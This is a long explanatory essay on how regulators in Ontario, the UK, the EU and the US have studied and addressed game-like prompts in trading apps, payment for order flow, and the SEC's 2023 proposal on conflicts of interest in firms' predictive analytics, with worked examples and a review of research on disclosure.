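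The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) describes an experiment in which one group earned points of negligible value for buying or selling stocks, a second group saw a list of the most traded stocks, and a control group saw neither feature. The points group made 39% more trades than the control group. The list did not increase the number of trades, but people who saw it were 14% more likely to trade the stocks on it.

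Points thus influenced how often people traded, and the list what they traded. A broker paid per order would profit directly from the points, but the list might cause more harm if it led many customers into the same overpriced stock.

The OSC (2024) then ran a second trial with more than 3,500 participants, which measured trading in stocks that the simulated platform promoted. People who could copy the trades of a "high performing" user traded 18% more in those stocks, according to the OSC's investor education site, GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca.

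*Digital engagement practices*, published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in June 2024, describes a larger experiment in which more than 9,000 consumers used an experimental trading app. The researchers tested flashing prices, push notifications, a leaderboard of traders, and points combined with a prize draw. Finextra, a financial technology news site, reported that notifications increased the number of trades by 11%, and points with a prize draw by 12%. The share of trades in risky investments also rose, by 8% with notifications and 6% with the prize draw. The FCA found some evidence of larger effects on women and on people with low financial literacy.

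Researchers assigned the features at random in these trials, so the features very likely caused the differences. But the trials used simulated platforms, and people may trade more cautiously with their own money. They may also get bored with points after a month, or develop a habit that a short experiment would not detect. The size of the effect also depends on the details, since a notification about a falling share price is quite different from one about a prize.

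Records from real apps avoid some of these problems but make it harder to tell cause from effect. The FCA's *Playing the market* uses trading data from several platforms that customers mainly use on their phones. It found that apps with more digital engagement practices tend to attract younger, lower-income users who trade more often and often earn lower returns, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA’s Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws*. The features may have caused the extra trading, or people who already wanted to trade often may have preferred those apps.

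The OSC also reviewed earlier research on real investors. In one study, trades made after a notification about a stock's performance had leverage (exposure beyond the investor's own money) averaging 19 percentage points higher than other trades. The effect was stronger among younger and less experienced investors. Massachusetts largely left this kind of notification alone, perhaps because it seems more informative than features like confetti.

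### Does more trading hurt customers?

Barber, Huang, Odean and Schwarz examined what happened to stocks that Robinhood customers rushed to buy in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (2022). They identified these stocks by looking for sharp increases in the number of customers who held them. Over the next 20 days, the top stocks purchased each day returned an average of 4.7 percentage points less than a benchmark would predict, a figure that the OSC also cites.

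The researchers also used Robinhood's outages as a natural experiment. During outages, trading fell more in stocks that were getting a lot of attention than in others, which suggests that Robinhood customers were especially drawn to such stocks. The researchers attributed this partly to the customers' inexperience and partly to the app's design.

The data recorded how many people held a stock, but not what they paid or when they sold. The -4.7% therefore does not measure customers' losses, and it applies to the most heavily bought stocks, not to a typical purchase. Other investors may fare differently. The OSC describes a study of two German banks in which displaying "top movers" prominently did not appear to affect returns. Those customers averaged 45 years old and had nine years of investing experience.

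The OSC relied on *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, a 2000 paper by Barber and Odean, to argue that extra trading is harmful in general. They studied 66,465 households with accounts at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The most active traders earned 11.4% a year while the market returned 17.9%. Much of that shortfall came from trading costs, including commissions that Robinhood does not charge. Frequent traders still lose money to the gap between buying and selling prices, and they may owe more tax, but these figures probably overstate the cost of an extra trade today.

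Some extra trades are good for customers. A notification might persuade someone to invest cash left idle for years, or to sell part of a large holding in a single company. In February 2026, the OSC published a third study, which tested whether game-like features could be useful. It recruited over 4,000 Canadians (Mondo Visione, *Ontario Securities Commission Publishes Research On Using Gamification To Improve Investor Outcomes*, 2026). Each built a hypothetical $10,000 portfolio from eight stocks, according to Wealth Professional's *OSC research finds gamification can support better investor decisions*.

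The study tested four features, and each increased diversification by 3.5% to 4.5%, according to TradeInformer. The increases were modest, the exercise included only eight stocks, and the results do not show that investors would earn more or stay diversified. Still, they suggest that the harm comes less from game-like design than from what designers reward. A broker could give points for diversifying, but it would have to put diversification ahead of getting customers to trade.

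In another Canadian project, from June 2025 to February 2026, the Behavioural Insights Team worked with CIRO, the national self-regulatory body for investment dealers, on ways to help investors make riskier choices carefully. The final test focused on decisions about crypto, options and margin (borrowing to invest) when customers open accounts. Massachusetts accused Robinhood of failing at a similar stage, by approving customers for options trading when it should not have.

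### The SEC's 2021 request for comment

On August 27, 2021, eight months after the Massachusetts complaint, the SEC asked for public comment on digital engagement practices at brokers and advisers. The term covered behavioral prompts, differential marketing (showing different messages to different customers), game-like features and other design elements that engage retail investors online, as well as the analytical tools behind them. The OSC later adopted a version that includes features that engage investors "intentionally or unintentionally", so it would cover a harmful design even if the design had emerged from routine testing.

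The SEC was concerned that these features might lead people to trade more often, buy different products or change their investment strategies. It received more than 2,300 replies. Robinhood said its features made investing more accessible and denied that they were recommendations. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, said the existing rules, including Regulation Best Interest, were adequate. NASAA, which represents state securities regulators, and Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wanted the SEC to do more to protect customers. Better Markets also objected to payment for order flow. Both groups later filed briefs in the Massachusetts case.

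The industry reasonably objected to treating every list as a recommendation. A broker would have to consider whether each stock on a "most popular" list suited each customer who opened it, so it would probably remove the list, and perhaps useful features such as search suggestions. But if no list ever counts as a recommendation, a broker can steer millions of beginners towards the same few stocks without owing any of them a duty under Regulation Best Interest.

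In its 2022 report, the OSC suggested that regulators also ask whether a feature leads to behavior that is bad for investors on average. This would avoid the argument about recommendations, but firms hold most of the evidence it requires. The OSC's *Gamification Revisited* therefore encouraged trading platforms to run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a feature, to measure effects on customers' outcomes. An app that already tests which notification gets the most trades could use the same method to find which leaves customers better off.

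According to the OSC, members of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee proposed adding friction, such as delays, decision points, and prompts to think about a trade's possible long-term results. A short delay does almost no harm to a long-term investor but could reduce a broker's revenue, so there is good reason to doubt that many brokers would introduce one voluntarily. The SEC's 2023 proposal would have covered prompts to trade whether or not they were recommendations.

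### The European ban on payment for order flow

The European Union has banned payment for order flow, which remains legal in the United States. An amendment to the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation, in force since March 28, 2024, forbids investment firms to accept fees, commissions or other benefits from third parties for sending retail clients' orders to a particular trading venue. A firm may still pass on a venue's discount if only the client benefits. Countries where the practice already existed could let their firms continue it for domestic clients until June 30, 2026, and Germany, where several popular low-cost trading apps are based, did so. Under the regulation's timetable, the ban has covered the whole EU since July 2026.

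The ban deals directly with the routing conflict, since a market maker can no longer pay a broker to ignore a better price elsewhere. It does less about prompts, because a broker that replaces the payments with a charge of €1 per order still earns more when customers trade more. The incentive could even grow, since €1 is much more than the 20 cents in the earlier example, though customers can see the charge, which may make them hesitate. With a monthly subscription, the broker's revenue would no longer depend on how often customers trade, but it would still want to keep them interested enough to renew.

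There is also a case for payment for order flow. Robinhood told the Massachusetts court that its business model had pushed other brokers to eliminate commissions and had widened access to the market. Its median account held about $240, according to the Massachusetts Securities Division, so a $5 commission on a single trade would take about 2% of the balance. For customers who invest small amounts and trade rarely, payment for order flow may be a cheap way to pay a broker.

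There is some evidence from the UK that trading apps prompt customers to trade even without payment for order flow. British regulators have treated such payments on retail orders as incompatible with their rules since 2012, but the FCA still found UK trading apps using notifications and prize draws.

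## What the 2023 SEC proposal covered

On July 26, 2023, the SEC proposed rule 211(h)(2)-4 for advisers and rule 15l-2 for broker-dealers, both addressing conflicts of interest in the technology that firms use with investors. The two texts were nearly identical, so an adviser and a broker-dealer using the same software would have had much the same duty. Both rules relied on a power Congress gave the SEC in 2010 to restrict sales practices and conflicts of interest.

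The commissioners approved the proposal 3-2 along party lines, according to ICI, the fund industry's trade association. At the same meeting, they voted 5-0 to propose new conditions for the internet adviser exemption, which examiners had found many robo-advisers claiming wrongly (Powell, 2023, *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers*). Katten's *SEC Proposes Rules for IAs/BDs Regarding Digital Engagement Practices* reports that both proposals were on the chair's agenda for that spring and that the first followed the 2021 request for comment on digital engagement practices.

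### Why the SEC proposed a rule

The SEC was mainly worried about scale. A firm might use one model to generate advice and send it out through a chatbot, phone notifications and a robo-adviser. If the model favored investments that earned the firm more, the SEC argued, the conflict could quickly reach many investors. In the SEC's press release (2023), Chair Gary Gensler added that models were getting better at making predictions about each person. In *Statement on Conflicts of Interest*, Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw (2023) pointed to push notifications that firms may design to affect trading.

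The firm might not know about the conflict. It might have trained the model on data skewed towards its most profitable products, or the model's output might have shifted towards those products after launch. The SEC also described a more ordinary problem, in which a firm updates the prices of its own products but not those of its competitors.

Suppose a firm cuts its index fund's annual fee from 0.30% to 0.20%, and a competitor cuts the fee on an identical fund from 0.25% to 0.15%. If the firm's database has the new fee for its own fund but the old one for the competitor's, a program that looks for the cheapest fund will choose the firm's. A customer with $10,000 in that fund pays an extra $5 a year, and a million such customers pay an extra $5 million. The error is unintentional, and an engineer who read only the code would not find it.

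The SEC had little evidence that accidental biases in models were already hurting investors. It cited the Schwab case over preset cash levels as an example of actual harm. That case shows that an automated portfolio can benefit the firm that runs it, but not that a model had acquired a bias the firm didn't know about. The SEC also cited investors who said that conflicts in trading apps had undermined their faith in the markets, which is evidence of distrust more than of biased software. But a bias that nobody has noticed won't appear in an enforcement case, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that the problem was rare.

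The proposal would have required firms to take three steps. First, a firm would have to examine every covered technology that it used, or might foreseeably use, in an investor interaction and identify any conflict of interest, partly through testing. Second, it would have to determine whether the conflict put its own interest ahead of investors'. Third, it would have to eliminate any such conflict or neutralize its effect. The firm would also need written policies and records of this work. These duties would have applied only to firms that used covered technology in investor interactions, so the proposal's reach depended on how the SEC defined "covered technology" and "investor interaction."

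### Covered technology

Under the proposed rules, a covered technology could be an algorithm, a model, a correlation matrix, any other analytical or computational function, or a similar method, as long as it did at least one of five things. It had to optimize for, predict, guide, forecast or direct "investment-related behaviors or outcomes". (A correlation matrix is a table showing how closely the returns on different assets move together.)

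The list of methods covers almost anything a firm could run on a computer, so any real limit has to come from the five verbs and the phrase "investment-related". The SEC read that phrase broadly too, to include referring a friend to the firm or trading more often, as well as buying, selling and holding securities.

One of the SEC's examples of a covered technology was a spreadsheet that calculates the best allocation to recommend, based on how stocks, bonds and other assets have performed at different stages of the business cycle. Advisers could have built such a spreadsheet decades ago, but the definition covered it because they use it to guide what clients invest in. The proposal's title refers to "predictive data analytics", the SEC's umbrella phrase for AI, machine learning and similar methods, but Sidley's *SEC Proposes Sweeping New Rules on Use of Data Analytics* pointed out that most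 observers would not use that phrase for everything the definition included.

The proposal also covered models that predict stock returns, even if they use no information about customers, because a return is an investment-related outcome. The SEC's example was a conditional autoencoder, a type of neural network. The proposal covered software that studies a customer's spending, browsing and social media posts to select research reports to send her, because it can influence her behavior.

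A less obvious example of a covered technology is an ordinary text program that a firm uses to draft or revise advertisements that direct people to its services. The program would have been covered because of how the firm used it, even if it contained no information about markets or the firm's revenue. The same program would presumably not have been covered if the firm used it only to write notices about holiday hours. It made no difference whether the firm built or licensed the program.

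The SEC gave three main examples of technology outside the definition:

- A web page that shows a customer her current balance and past performance only informs her. If the firm added a projection of what the account will be worth in 2040, the software behind it would be forecasting an outcome and would probably qualify.
- A model that predicts whether a customer will be approved for an affiliate's credit card does not affect her investments, even though the firm's corporate group may profit from the card.
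- A chatbot that resets passwords or helps customers dispute fraudulent activity does not affect their investments either.

The SEC described the proposal as technology neutral because it was not trying to decide which technologies firms should use. Commissioner Hester Peirce, who opposed it, called the agency's attitude "not neutral, but hostile" in *Through the Looking Glass* (Peirce 2023). The proposal did treat a spreadsheet and a neural network alike, but it was not neutral between using technology and doing without it. A broker who recommended a product after consulting a spreadsheet would have been using a covered technology, while one who recommended the same product purely on instinct would not.

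### Investor interaction

The proposed rules defined an investor interaction as "engaging or communicating with an investor". This included exercising discretion over an investor's account, giving the investor information and soliciting the investor's business. The definition covered interactions in any medium, including office conversations, text messages, websites and advertisements.

A firm could not have avoided the proposed rule by putting an employee between the model and the customer. The firm would still have been using the model in an investor interaction if a broker used it to generate a recommendation and then emailed that to a customer, or if an adviser read its analysis of a client's needs before a meeting and used it to make a suggestion.

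The SEC's argument about scale is weaker for indirect use, because a person can reject bad output and can speak to only a limited number of customers. But a large firm might give the same model to thousands of brokers. The SEC asked commenters whether indirect use raised the same concerns and whether to exclude it.

The proposal also counted trading in a client's account as an investor interaction, even if the firm sent the client no message at the time. This was essential for robo-advisers, which do much of their work, such as rebalancing portfolios overnight, without contacting anyone. Wahed's sale of clients' stocks to fund its own ETF would also have been an investor interaction, although the rule would have applied only if Wahed had used a covered technology to carry out the sale. The SEC asked whether existing law already dealt adequately with discretionary trading, which is a fair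 question because advisers owe a fiduciary duty across the whole relationship.

The proposal covered solicitation, so it applied to firms' dealings with people who were not yet customers. In one of the SEC's examples, a firm collects public data from the internet and uses it to choose whom to email. Just looking for new customers might not create a conflict that the firm would have to remove. But the SEC thought a conflict might exist if the firm used a chatbot to solicit only people whom the data showed to be heavy gamblers, expecting them to make risky investments that earned the firm more.

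Some uses of covered technology involved no investor interaction. For example, a firm could use a model to settle trades, invest its own money or predict how much cash it would need during the day. The SEC also included routing customers' orders in this group, calling it a "back office" process.

The proposal would have addressed the conflict in payment for order flow only where software encouraged customers to place orders, not where software chose which market maker received them. The SEC noted that brokers already had to seek the best available terms for their customers, and it had proposed a separate rule on that duty in December 2022. That division is sensible if the separate rule works, but it would have let a firm check its app thoroughly for conflicts while ignoring one in its routing software.

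### The "solely for purposes" test

The proposal excluded two kinds of communication from its definition of an investor interaction. The first was communication "solely for purposes of meeting legal or regulatory obligations", such as asking a customer to verify a transaction that a firm's model had flagged as suspicious. The second was communication that provided only clerical, ministerial or general administrative support, such as telling a customer when a branch opens or connecting her to the right department.

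An interaction could serve both of these purposes and still qualify, but any third purpose would disqualify it. For example, advisers have to send clients their Form ADV brochure every year. If a firm included a link to a platform with features that prompt people to trade, the SEC would have treated the link as an investor interaction, because no law required it.

Many of the excluded interactions probably did not involve a covered technology anyway. A password-reset chatbot has no effect on investments, so a firm would not have needed an exclusion for it. The SEC acknowledged this overlap and asked whether the exclusion for legal obligations added anything.

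A chatbot that resets passwords and also advises customers on when to buy a certain fund would not have qualified for the exclusions, because its purpose is not solely administrative. Under the SEC's reading, the firm would have had to consider all of the chatbot's functions when looking for conflicts, including the password resets.

The rule's wording is a little less clear than the SEC's explanation, because it excludes certain interactions rather than certain technologies. A customer who only asks a chatbot for a new password has arguably had a purely administrative interaction, even if the chatbot also gives investment advice. The practical difference may have been small, since the firm would have had to examine the chatbot anyway because of that advice. The SEC asked whether tools with two uses needed different treatment.

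A cautious firm could have run two chatbots, one for support and one for investment questions. Keeping them separate is easy if the support chatbot works from a fixed menu, but harder if it is generative, since it may answer a question about stocks if a customer asks one, and the proposed duty extended to reasonably foreseeable uses. The law firm Latham & Watkins advised firms to limit such chatbots to administrative matters in *SEC Proposes New Rules Targeting Use of Predictive Data Analytics*.

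### Who counted as an investor

For broker-dealers, the proposal defined an investor as a natural person, or that person's legal representative, who received or sought services mainly for personal, family or household purposes. This limited the broker rule to retail customers. The definition was probably somewhat wider than that of "retail customer" in Regulation Best Interest, since a person could qualify without receiving a recommendation, though Latham & Watkins called the two consistent. The SEC asked whether to narrow the definition to match Regulation Best Interest.

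For advisers, the proposal defined an investor as any current or prospective client, however wealthy or expert. The term also included current and prospective investors in any pooled investment vehicle that the firm advised, such as a mutual fund or hedge fund. The SEC reasoned that a firm could use an algorithm to target advertisements for a fund, or to design the fund's strategy, and create the same risks as it would for an individual client.

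The proposed rule for advisers would have covered institutions as well as the retail investors whom the SEC mostly described when explaining it. A pension fund with its own investment staff would have received the same protection as a beginner using a robo-adviser. The SEC asked whether investors in pooled funds needed less protection, and whether to limit the rule to retail investors.

The following table applies the definitions to a single covered technology, a model that predicts stock returns.

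| How a firm uses the model | Would the proposal have applied? |
|---|---|
| Investing the firm's own money | No, because there is no investor interaction |
| Trading in an adviser's client accounts without sending a message | Yes |
| Writing a broker's email to someone saving for her own retirement | Yes |
| Writing a broker's email to a pension fund | No, because the pension fund is not a natural person |
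| Writing an adviser's email to a pension fund that is its client | Yes |
| Running a hedge fund's strategy | Yes, if the fund's adviser must register with the SEC |

The proposed rules did not define "prospective investor." The SEC asked whether the term should include anyone who downloads a firm's app, creates a login or visits its website. Under the broadest definition, a broker might have owed duties to someone who visited its home page once.

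### Beyond the recommendation

The most important change for trading apps was that the proposal, unlike Regulation Best Interest, would have applied even without a recommendation. A broker that used a covered technology to make a recommendation would have had to comply with both rules. If it used the technology in another kind of investor interaction, only the new rule would have applied, according to Latham & Watkins.

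The SEC said investor interactions could include communications that regulators had generally not treated as recommendations, such as research pages where customers look up reports, news, prices and charts, and email alerts that customers set up for stocks on their watch lists. The SEC wanted the rule to cover communications that were designed to guide investors towards an investment-related action or had that effect. A firm whose testing produced a prompt that increased trading could not have avoided the rule by showing that nobody intended the increase.

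The proposal imposed duties on a firm only if it used a covered technology in an investor interaction, so purely informative technology was outside the proposal, as the SEC stated. For example, a page with a plain price chart gives an investor information, but nothing in it predicts or guides her behavior. If the firm uses her browsing history to decide which stocks appear at the top, the page then includes a covered technology.

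Robinhood's "100 Most Popular" list is a borderline case. Everyone saw the same list, so it involved no personal prediction. But the SEC explained that covered technology included features that "nudge, prompt, cue, solicit, or influence" investors' behavior, and a notification that sends an undecided beginner to the list fits that description well. Robinhood would probably have had to examine both the list and the notification for conflicts. It could have kept them if it reasonably concluded that they did not put its interest ahead of its customers'.

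### Interests the proposal left out

Although the proposal's definitions were broad, the set of interests it covered was fairly narrow. Under the proposal, a conflict existed when a covered technology took into consideration an interest of the firm or of a natural person associated with the firm, such as an employee. It did not mention the interests of other companies.

Under the proposal, a developer's interest in software licensed to a robo-adviser would therefore not have counted as a conflict by itself. The 2017 staff guidance describes an algorithm that a robo-adviser gets at a discount and that steers clients into products that pay the developer. The SEC would have had to show that this algorithm also took the robo-adviser's interest into account, perhaps because of the discount.

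Under the proposal, mistakes that benefited outsiders rather than the firm were not conflicts of interest either. If bad data led a program to recommend a competitor's fund when the firm's own was cheaper, the customer would lose money, but the firm would gain nothing. The SEC said that existing standards of conduct would still apply to such mistakes.

The omission of affiliated companies was more serious, because affiliated banks were central to the Schwab case and, later, the Ally case. If an adviser designs its software around its sister bank's profits, the interest built into the software is arguably the bank's, not the adviser's.

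The SEC nonetheless said that the proposal would require firms to look for the kind of conflict in the Schwab case. It could have argued that the adviser had an interest of its own, since the bank's revenue helped pay for a service with no advisory fee. That argument is reasonable, but a firm could have contested it. The SEC could have avoided that dispute by including affiliates in the definition. In its questions to commenters, it acknowledged that many of its cases over undisclosed conflicts had involved affiliates, and asked whether to extend the rules to companies that control a firm, are controlled by it or share an owner with it.

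## Which conflicts had to be removed, and why disclosure was not enough

The 2023 proposal would have required a firm to determine which conflicts in its covered technology put its own interest ahead of investors', and to eliminate or neutralize those conflicts. Disclosure would not have been enough, even if every customer consented. This would have been a large change for advisers, who can usually keep a conflict if they disclose it fully and the client agrees.

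### Any consideration of the firm's interest

Under the proposal, a conflict existed whenever a covered technology factored in an interest of the firm or its staff, however little weight that interest had. A model with a thousand inputs had a conflict if one of them was the firm's revenue, even if the model recommended the best product for the customer.

The SEC chose a broad definition because it thought firms could not always tell harmful conflicts from harmless ones in advance. If the firm's profit is one of three inputs to a formula, its effect may be obvious, but if it is one of thousands, the firm may have to test the model to find out whether that input ever changes the result.

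A program can also factor in revenue indirectly. Suppose a broker earns money from every trade, and its software favors whichever messages lead to the most trades. The software contains no revenue figures, but the number of trades serves as a proxy for revenue. The SEC gave the similar example of encouraging customers to open more profitable options or margin accounts.

The SEC acknowledged that economists usually define a conflict more narrowly, as a situation in which one party can gain by acting against the other. It asked whether another name, such as "technology conflict", would be less confusing. A different name probably would have helped, because many of the conflicts in a firm's records would have been harmless, and an outsider reading a list of 200 "conflicts of interest" could easily have thought the firm was corrupt.

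### When the firm's interest came first

The SEC set no numerical threshold for deciding whether a conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's. The firm had to form a reasonable belief about this, based on the technology, its likely use, its results and the investor's interests.

One of the SEC's examples is an adviser that models a company's finances to decide whether its clients should invest. The model shows both the clients' potential return and the performance fee the adviser would earn. The fee creates a conflict under the definition, but the adviser would not have to change the model if the result was at least as good for clients as it would have been without the fee. If the model screens out investments with acceptable returns because the fee would be too small, it puts the adviser's interest ahead of the clients'.

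This example suggests testing for a conflict by removing the firm's interest from the model, running it again and seeing whether investors do better. The SEC did not apply this test consistently. In another example, software tells investors to "hold steady" in a volatile market, but only after they have withdrawn a certain amount of fee-earning assets. The SEC treated the withdrawals as a proxy for the firm's revenue, yet still thought the firm could reasonably keep the message as it was if the main purpose was to stop investors from overreacting.

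That seems too generous. If the message helps investors, they need it as soon as the market becomes volatile, but the withdrawal trigger delays it until the firm starts losing money.

The examples also conflict on how to treat equally good investments. In the example of the adviser's performance fee, an equally good result for clients was enough. But the SEC also described a broker whose algorithm selects investment ideas to show customers. It said the broker put its own interest first if the algorithm tended to give investments that were profitable for the broker more prominence than others "of equal or better quality". On that reading, a broker could not list its own fund above an identical one, even though a customer who chose it would lose nothing.

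If a firm could not tell whether a model put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, even with features that explain the model's output, the SEC said the firm should generally assume that it had to eliminate or neutralize the conflict or stop using the technology. A firm that chose a model it could not understand would therefore have had to act without knowing whether the model favored the firm.

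### Eliminating or neutralizing the conflict

A firm could eliminate a conflict by ending the practice that caused it or by removing its own interest from the information the technology used. For example, a robo-adviser that steered clients into its own funds could delete any data that identified those funds. Replacing revenue data with a proxy for revenue would not count as eliminating the conflict.

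A firm could neutralize a conflict by leaving its own interest in the system but preventing it from coming before the investor's. It could add a "counterweight", such as more information that favors the investor, or give more weight to factors like cost. Trained employees could also check the output before passing it on. Neutralizing is stricter than mitigating, which under existing law can mean reducing a conflict and disclosing the rest.

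These remedies can produce different results. Suppose a robo-adviser scores each fund by adding the client's expected yearly return after fees to half of what the firm earns from the fund. An outside fund has an expected return of 5.00% and earns the firm nothing, while the firm's own fund has an expected return of 4.90% and earns the firm 0.40%. The firm's fund scores 5.10 and the outside fund scores 5.00, so the robo-adviser chooses the firm's fund. On $100,000, the client gives up $100 a year in expected returns so that the firm can earn $400.

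The table shows which fund the program would choose after various changes. In the closer pair, the in-house fund has an expected return of 4.97%. The last column uses the original funds, but the firm's data overstate the outside fund's fee by 0.15 percentage points, so its return appears to be 4.85%.

| Change to the program | Original pair | Closer pair | Original pair with a wrong fee |
|---|---|---|---|
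| None | In-house | In-house | In-house |
| Add a tenth of the firm's revenue instead of half | Outside | In-house | In-house |
| Delete the revenue term | Outside | Outside | In-house |
| Use revenue only to break ties | Outside | Outside | In-house |
| Correct the fee but keep the revenue term | In-house | In-house | In-house |
| Correct the fee and delete the revenue term | Outside | Outside | Outside |

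With the smaller weight, revenue adds 0.04 points to the in-house fund's score, which is enough to overcome a gap of 0.03 points but not one of 0.10. Any weight above zero has this problem if two funds are close enough. A counterweight may not prevent it, because multiplying the weight on the client's return by five has the same effect as dividing the weight on revenue by five. A firm that relied on a counterweight would have to check that it was large enough for the closest funds on its menu.

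Using revenue only to break ties protects the client in every pair, provided the program measures her return correctly. If it rounds returns to the nearest tenth of a point, 4.97% and 5.00% both become 5.0%, and the program picks the fund that earns the firm more. Few forecasts are accurate to a tenth of a point, so a firm could honestly describe many funds as equal and choose its own funds every time. The SEC's remark about investments of equal quality also leaves some doubt about whether it would have accepted this remedy.

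Deleting the revenue term is simpler and safer, but it doesn't correct a wrong fee. It also doesn't remove the firm's incentive, since the firm still earns more when the program happens to choose the in-house fund. An adviser that eliminated the conflict as the proposal defined it would still have had a conflict under general law and would have had to disclose it.

### Deadlines and exceptions

A firm would have had to act "promptly" after it determined, or reasonably should have determined, that a conflict put its interest ahead of investors', so it could not have delayed the deadline by failing to look for conflicts. If it found the conflict before launch, it would have had to fix it before launch.

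After launch, the time allowed to fix a conflict would have depended on the repair, since a firm can change a setting quickly but may need much longer to rewrite and retest code. Until the repair was finished, the firm would still have owed its existing duties to customers and might have had to switch the technology off. The SEC accepted that switching it off could sometimes do more harm than the conflict, as might happen if a robo-adviser's rebalancing software were turned off during a market crash. The firm could then have kept using the technology while monitoring it closely.

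The main exception was for conflicts that existed "solely" because a firm wanted to open a new account. Without it, almost any software that helped a firm advertise would have been suspect, because firms earn money from new customers. The exception did not cover efforts to get customers to buy a particular investment or to open a margin or options account.

Some cases would have been hard to classify, such as a message inviting someone to open a retirement account and fund it with savings from a workplace plan. The firm wants a new account, but it also wants the person to move money that might be better left in the plan. The word "solely" suggests that the exception would not have applied. The SEC did not discuss this case, but it did ask whether to withhold the exception from firms that target particular people for especially profitable accounts.

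The SEC also considered an exemption for very large datasets that a firm had no reason to think biased, but it worried that this would discourage firms from testing their data.

### The SEC's case against relying on disclosure

The SEC argued, in part, that a disclosure accurately describing a machine learning model could be long and highly technical, and that many customers would not understand it. But a client can understand a conflict without understanding the model. She needs to know that the firm earns more if she buys its fund, and roughly what this costs her. The cost is harder to explain, because the firm may not know how strongly the model favors its fund.

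Opacity is a more serious problem, because a firm cannot disclose a bias it has not found. Warning customers that the model "may" favor the firm would be the kind of vague statement that the SEC criticized in 2019. But the firm cannot remove an undiscovered bias either. Opacity is therefore a good reason to make firms test their models, but not to reject disclosure, since a firm that has found a bias can disclose it as well as remove it.

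The SEC also argued that a conflict can spread too quickly and widely for a firm to address it through timely disclosure. Automation increases the damage, but a firm can send a notice to a million customers as easily as it can send them a recommendation. Speed matters more when a bias is new. If a model starts to favor the firm's products on Monday and the firm notices on Friday, customers have acted on the model's advice for four days without a warning.

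Conflicts are harder to disclose when a model keeps changing. A model that learns from customers' behavior might promote in-house funds in March and frequent trading in June. A single disclosure for the whole relationship would be too general to be much use, and customers would stop reading disclosures that came with every interaction. This argument is convincing for such models, but it does not apply to a fixed cash minimum, which a firm can describe once.

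The SEC's best argument was about prompts that influence customers before they stop to think. These prompts exploit psychological biases, so disclosure may not help. A customer may know that her broker profits from her trades and still tap a notification about a soaring stock. Software can also track which messages get her to trade and keep sending them until trading becomes a habit.

The SEC also gave the example of a chatbot trained on a firm's past conversations with investors. If the firm had favored conversations that earned it more money, the chatbot might learn to overcome investors' resistance. Disclosure is supposed to make investors more resistant to biased advice, so a chatbot that had learned this would work against the disclosure.

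The SEC considered instead requiring firms to describe their technologies, data and conflicts in a short, standardized disclosure, which might have helped customers compare firms. It doubted that this would be enough, because some customers might ignore the information and others might overreact and reject good advice.

It cited a 2004 experiment on disclosing mortgage brokers' pay, by James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The disclosure led more people to choose expensive loans, because it biased them against brokers' loans even when those were cheaper. The finding is worrying for disclosure rules, although the problem may have been that only brokers had to disclose their pay.

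### The case for disclosure and consent

Disclosure and consent have been the usual way to deal with advisers' conflicts since *Capital Gains*. Robinhood defended this approach in its 2021 comments on digital engagement practices. It argued that conflicts are not new in finance, and that the Advisers Act's disclosure requirements and Regulation Best Interest are both based on the assumption that investors can handle conflicts after adequate disclosure.

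Another objection is that a rule ignoring clients' consent stops them from accepting a conflict in return for a lower price. A client may reasonably make that trade, just as a shopper may buy a store's own brand knowing that the store earns more from it. The SEC would answer that the client can still buy the product, as long as the software does not put the firm's interest first when recommending it.

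A harder objection for the SEC to answer is that its 2019 interpretation already requires advisers to eliminate or mitigate conflicts that are too complex to disclose. The SEC acknowledged that, for technologies with such conflicts, the proposal would specify the steps an adviser had to take but would not change the adviser's underlying obligation.

For advisers, then, the proposal would have mattered most for conflicts that a firm *can* explain. The SEC's arguments about opacity and constant change do not justify treating those conflicts differently. The arguments apply to a neural network that retrains itself every night, but not to a spreadsheet with one line that favors the firm's fund, and the proposal covered both. The SEC seems to have recognized this problem, because it asked commenters whether disclosure was more appropriate for some conflicts than for others.

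The SEC could still defend a single rule on practical grounds. The 2019 interpretation leaves each adviser to judge whether its clients can understand a conflict, and an adviser that profits from the conflict has an incentive to decide that they can. A rule that applied to all covered technology would have avoided this problem, but it would also have banned some arrangements that well-informed clients would have accepted.

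The case for the proposal was stronger for broker-dealers, because it would have covered prompts that are not recommendations, and Regulation Best Interest does not cover those.

### Experiments on disclosing conflicts

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) points out that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Several experiments suggest that this is risky. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally do not discount advice from biased advisers as much as they should, even when they know about the conflict. It also found that disclosure can make the advice itself worse. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may exaggerate more because they feel they have done their moral duty, or because they expect the client to discount what they say.

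Suppose an adviser would overstate an investment's value by $200 if the client did not know about his conflict, and by $500 if she did. After reading the disclosure, she subtracts $200 from his figure. She now overestimates the value by $300 instead of $200, so the disclosure has left her worse off. It would have helped her only if she had subtracted more than $300. (These figures are invented to show how the two effects combine.)

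The first two studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined why advisers give more biased advice after disclosure, and the third examined how disclosure backfires on the people receiving it. In experiments published in 2013, Sah and others found that disclosure can also reduce clients' trust in advice while increasing the pressure they feel to follow it.

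These findings apply only partly to software. Disclosure cannot make a program feel morally free to exaggerate, but it might have that effect on the program's designers, particularly if a lawyer has told them that the brochure covers every conflict. Clients may also feel less pressure to follow advice they distrust when it comes from an app. They often avoid seeking a second opinion for fear of insulting a human adviser, but few have that worry about a robo-adviser. Still, there is no obvious reason why people would discount biased advice more accurately when it comes from a program than when it comes from a person.

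Disclosure can fail even if clients are perfectly rational. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) models a seller who earns more from some products than others and chooses what to reveal about each. The buyer treats the seller's silence as a bad sign, but the seller can still steer her towards profitable products by choosing when to stay silent. Telling the buyer about the seller's interests does not necessarily make the advice more informative. Likewise, a client who knows that a robo-adviser profits from its own funds may still not learn anything about the funds it left out.

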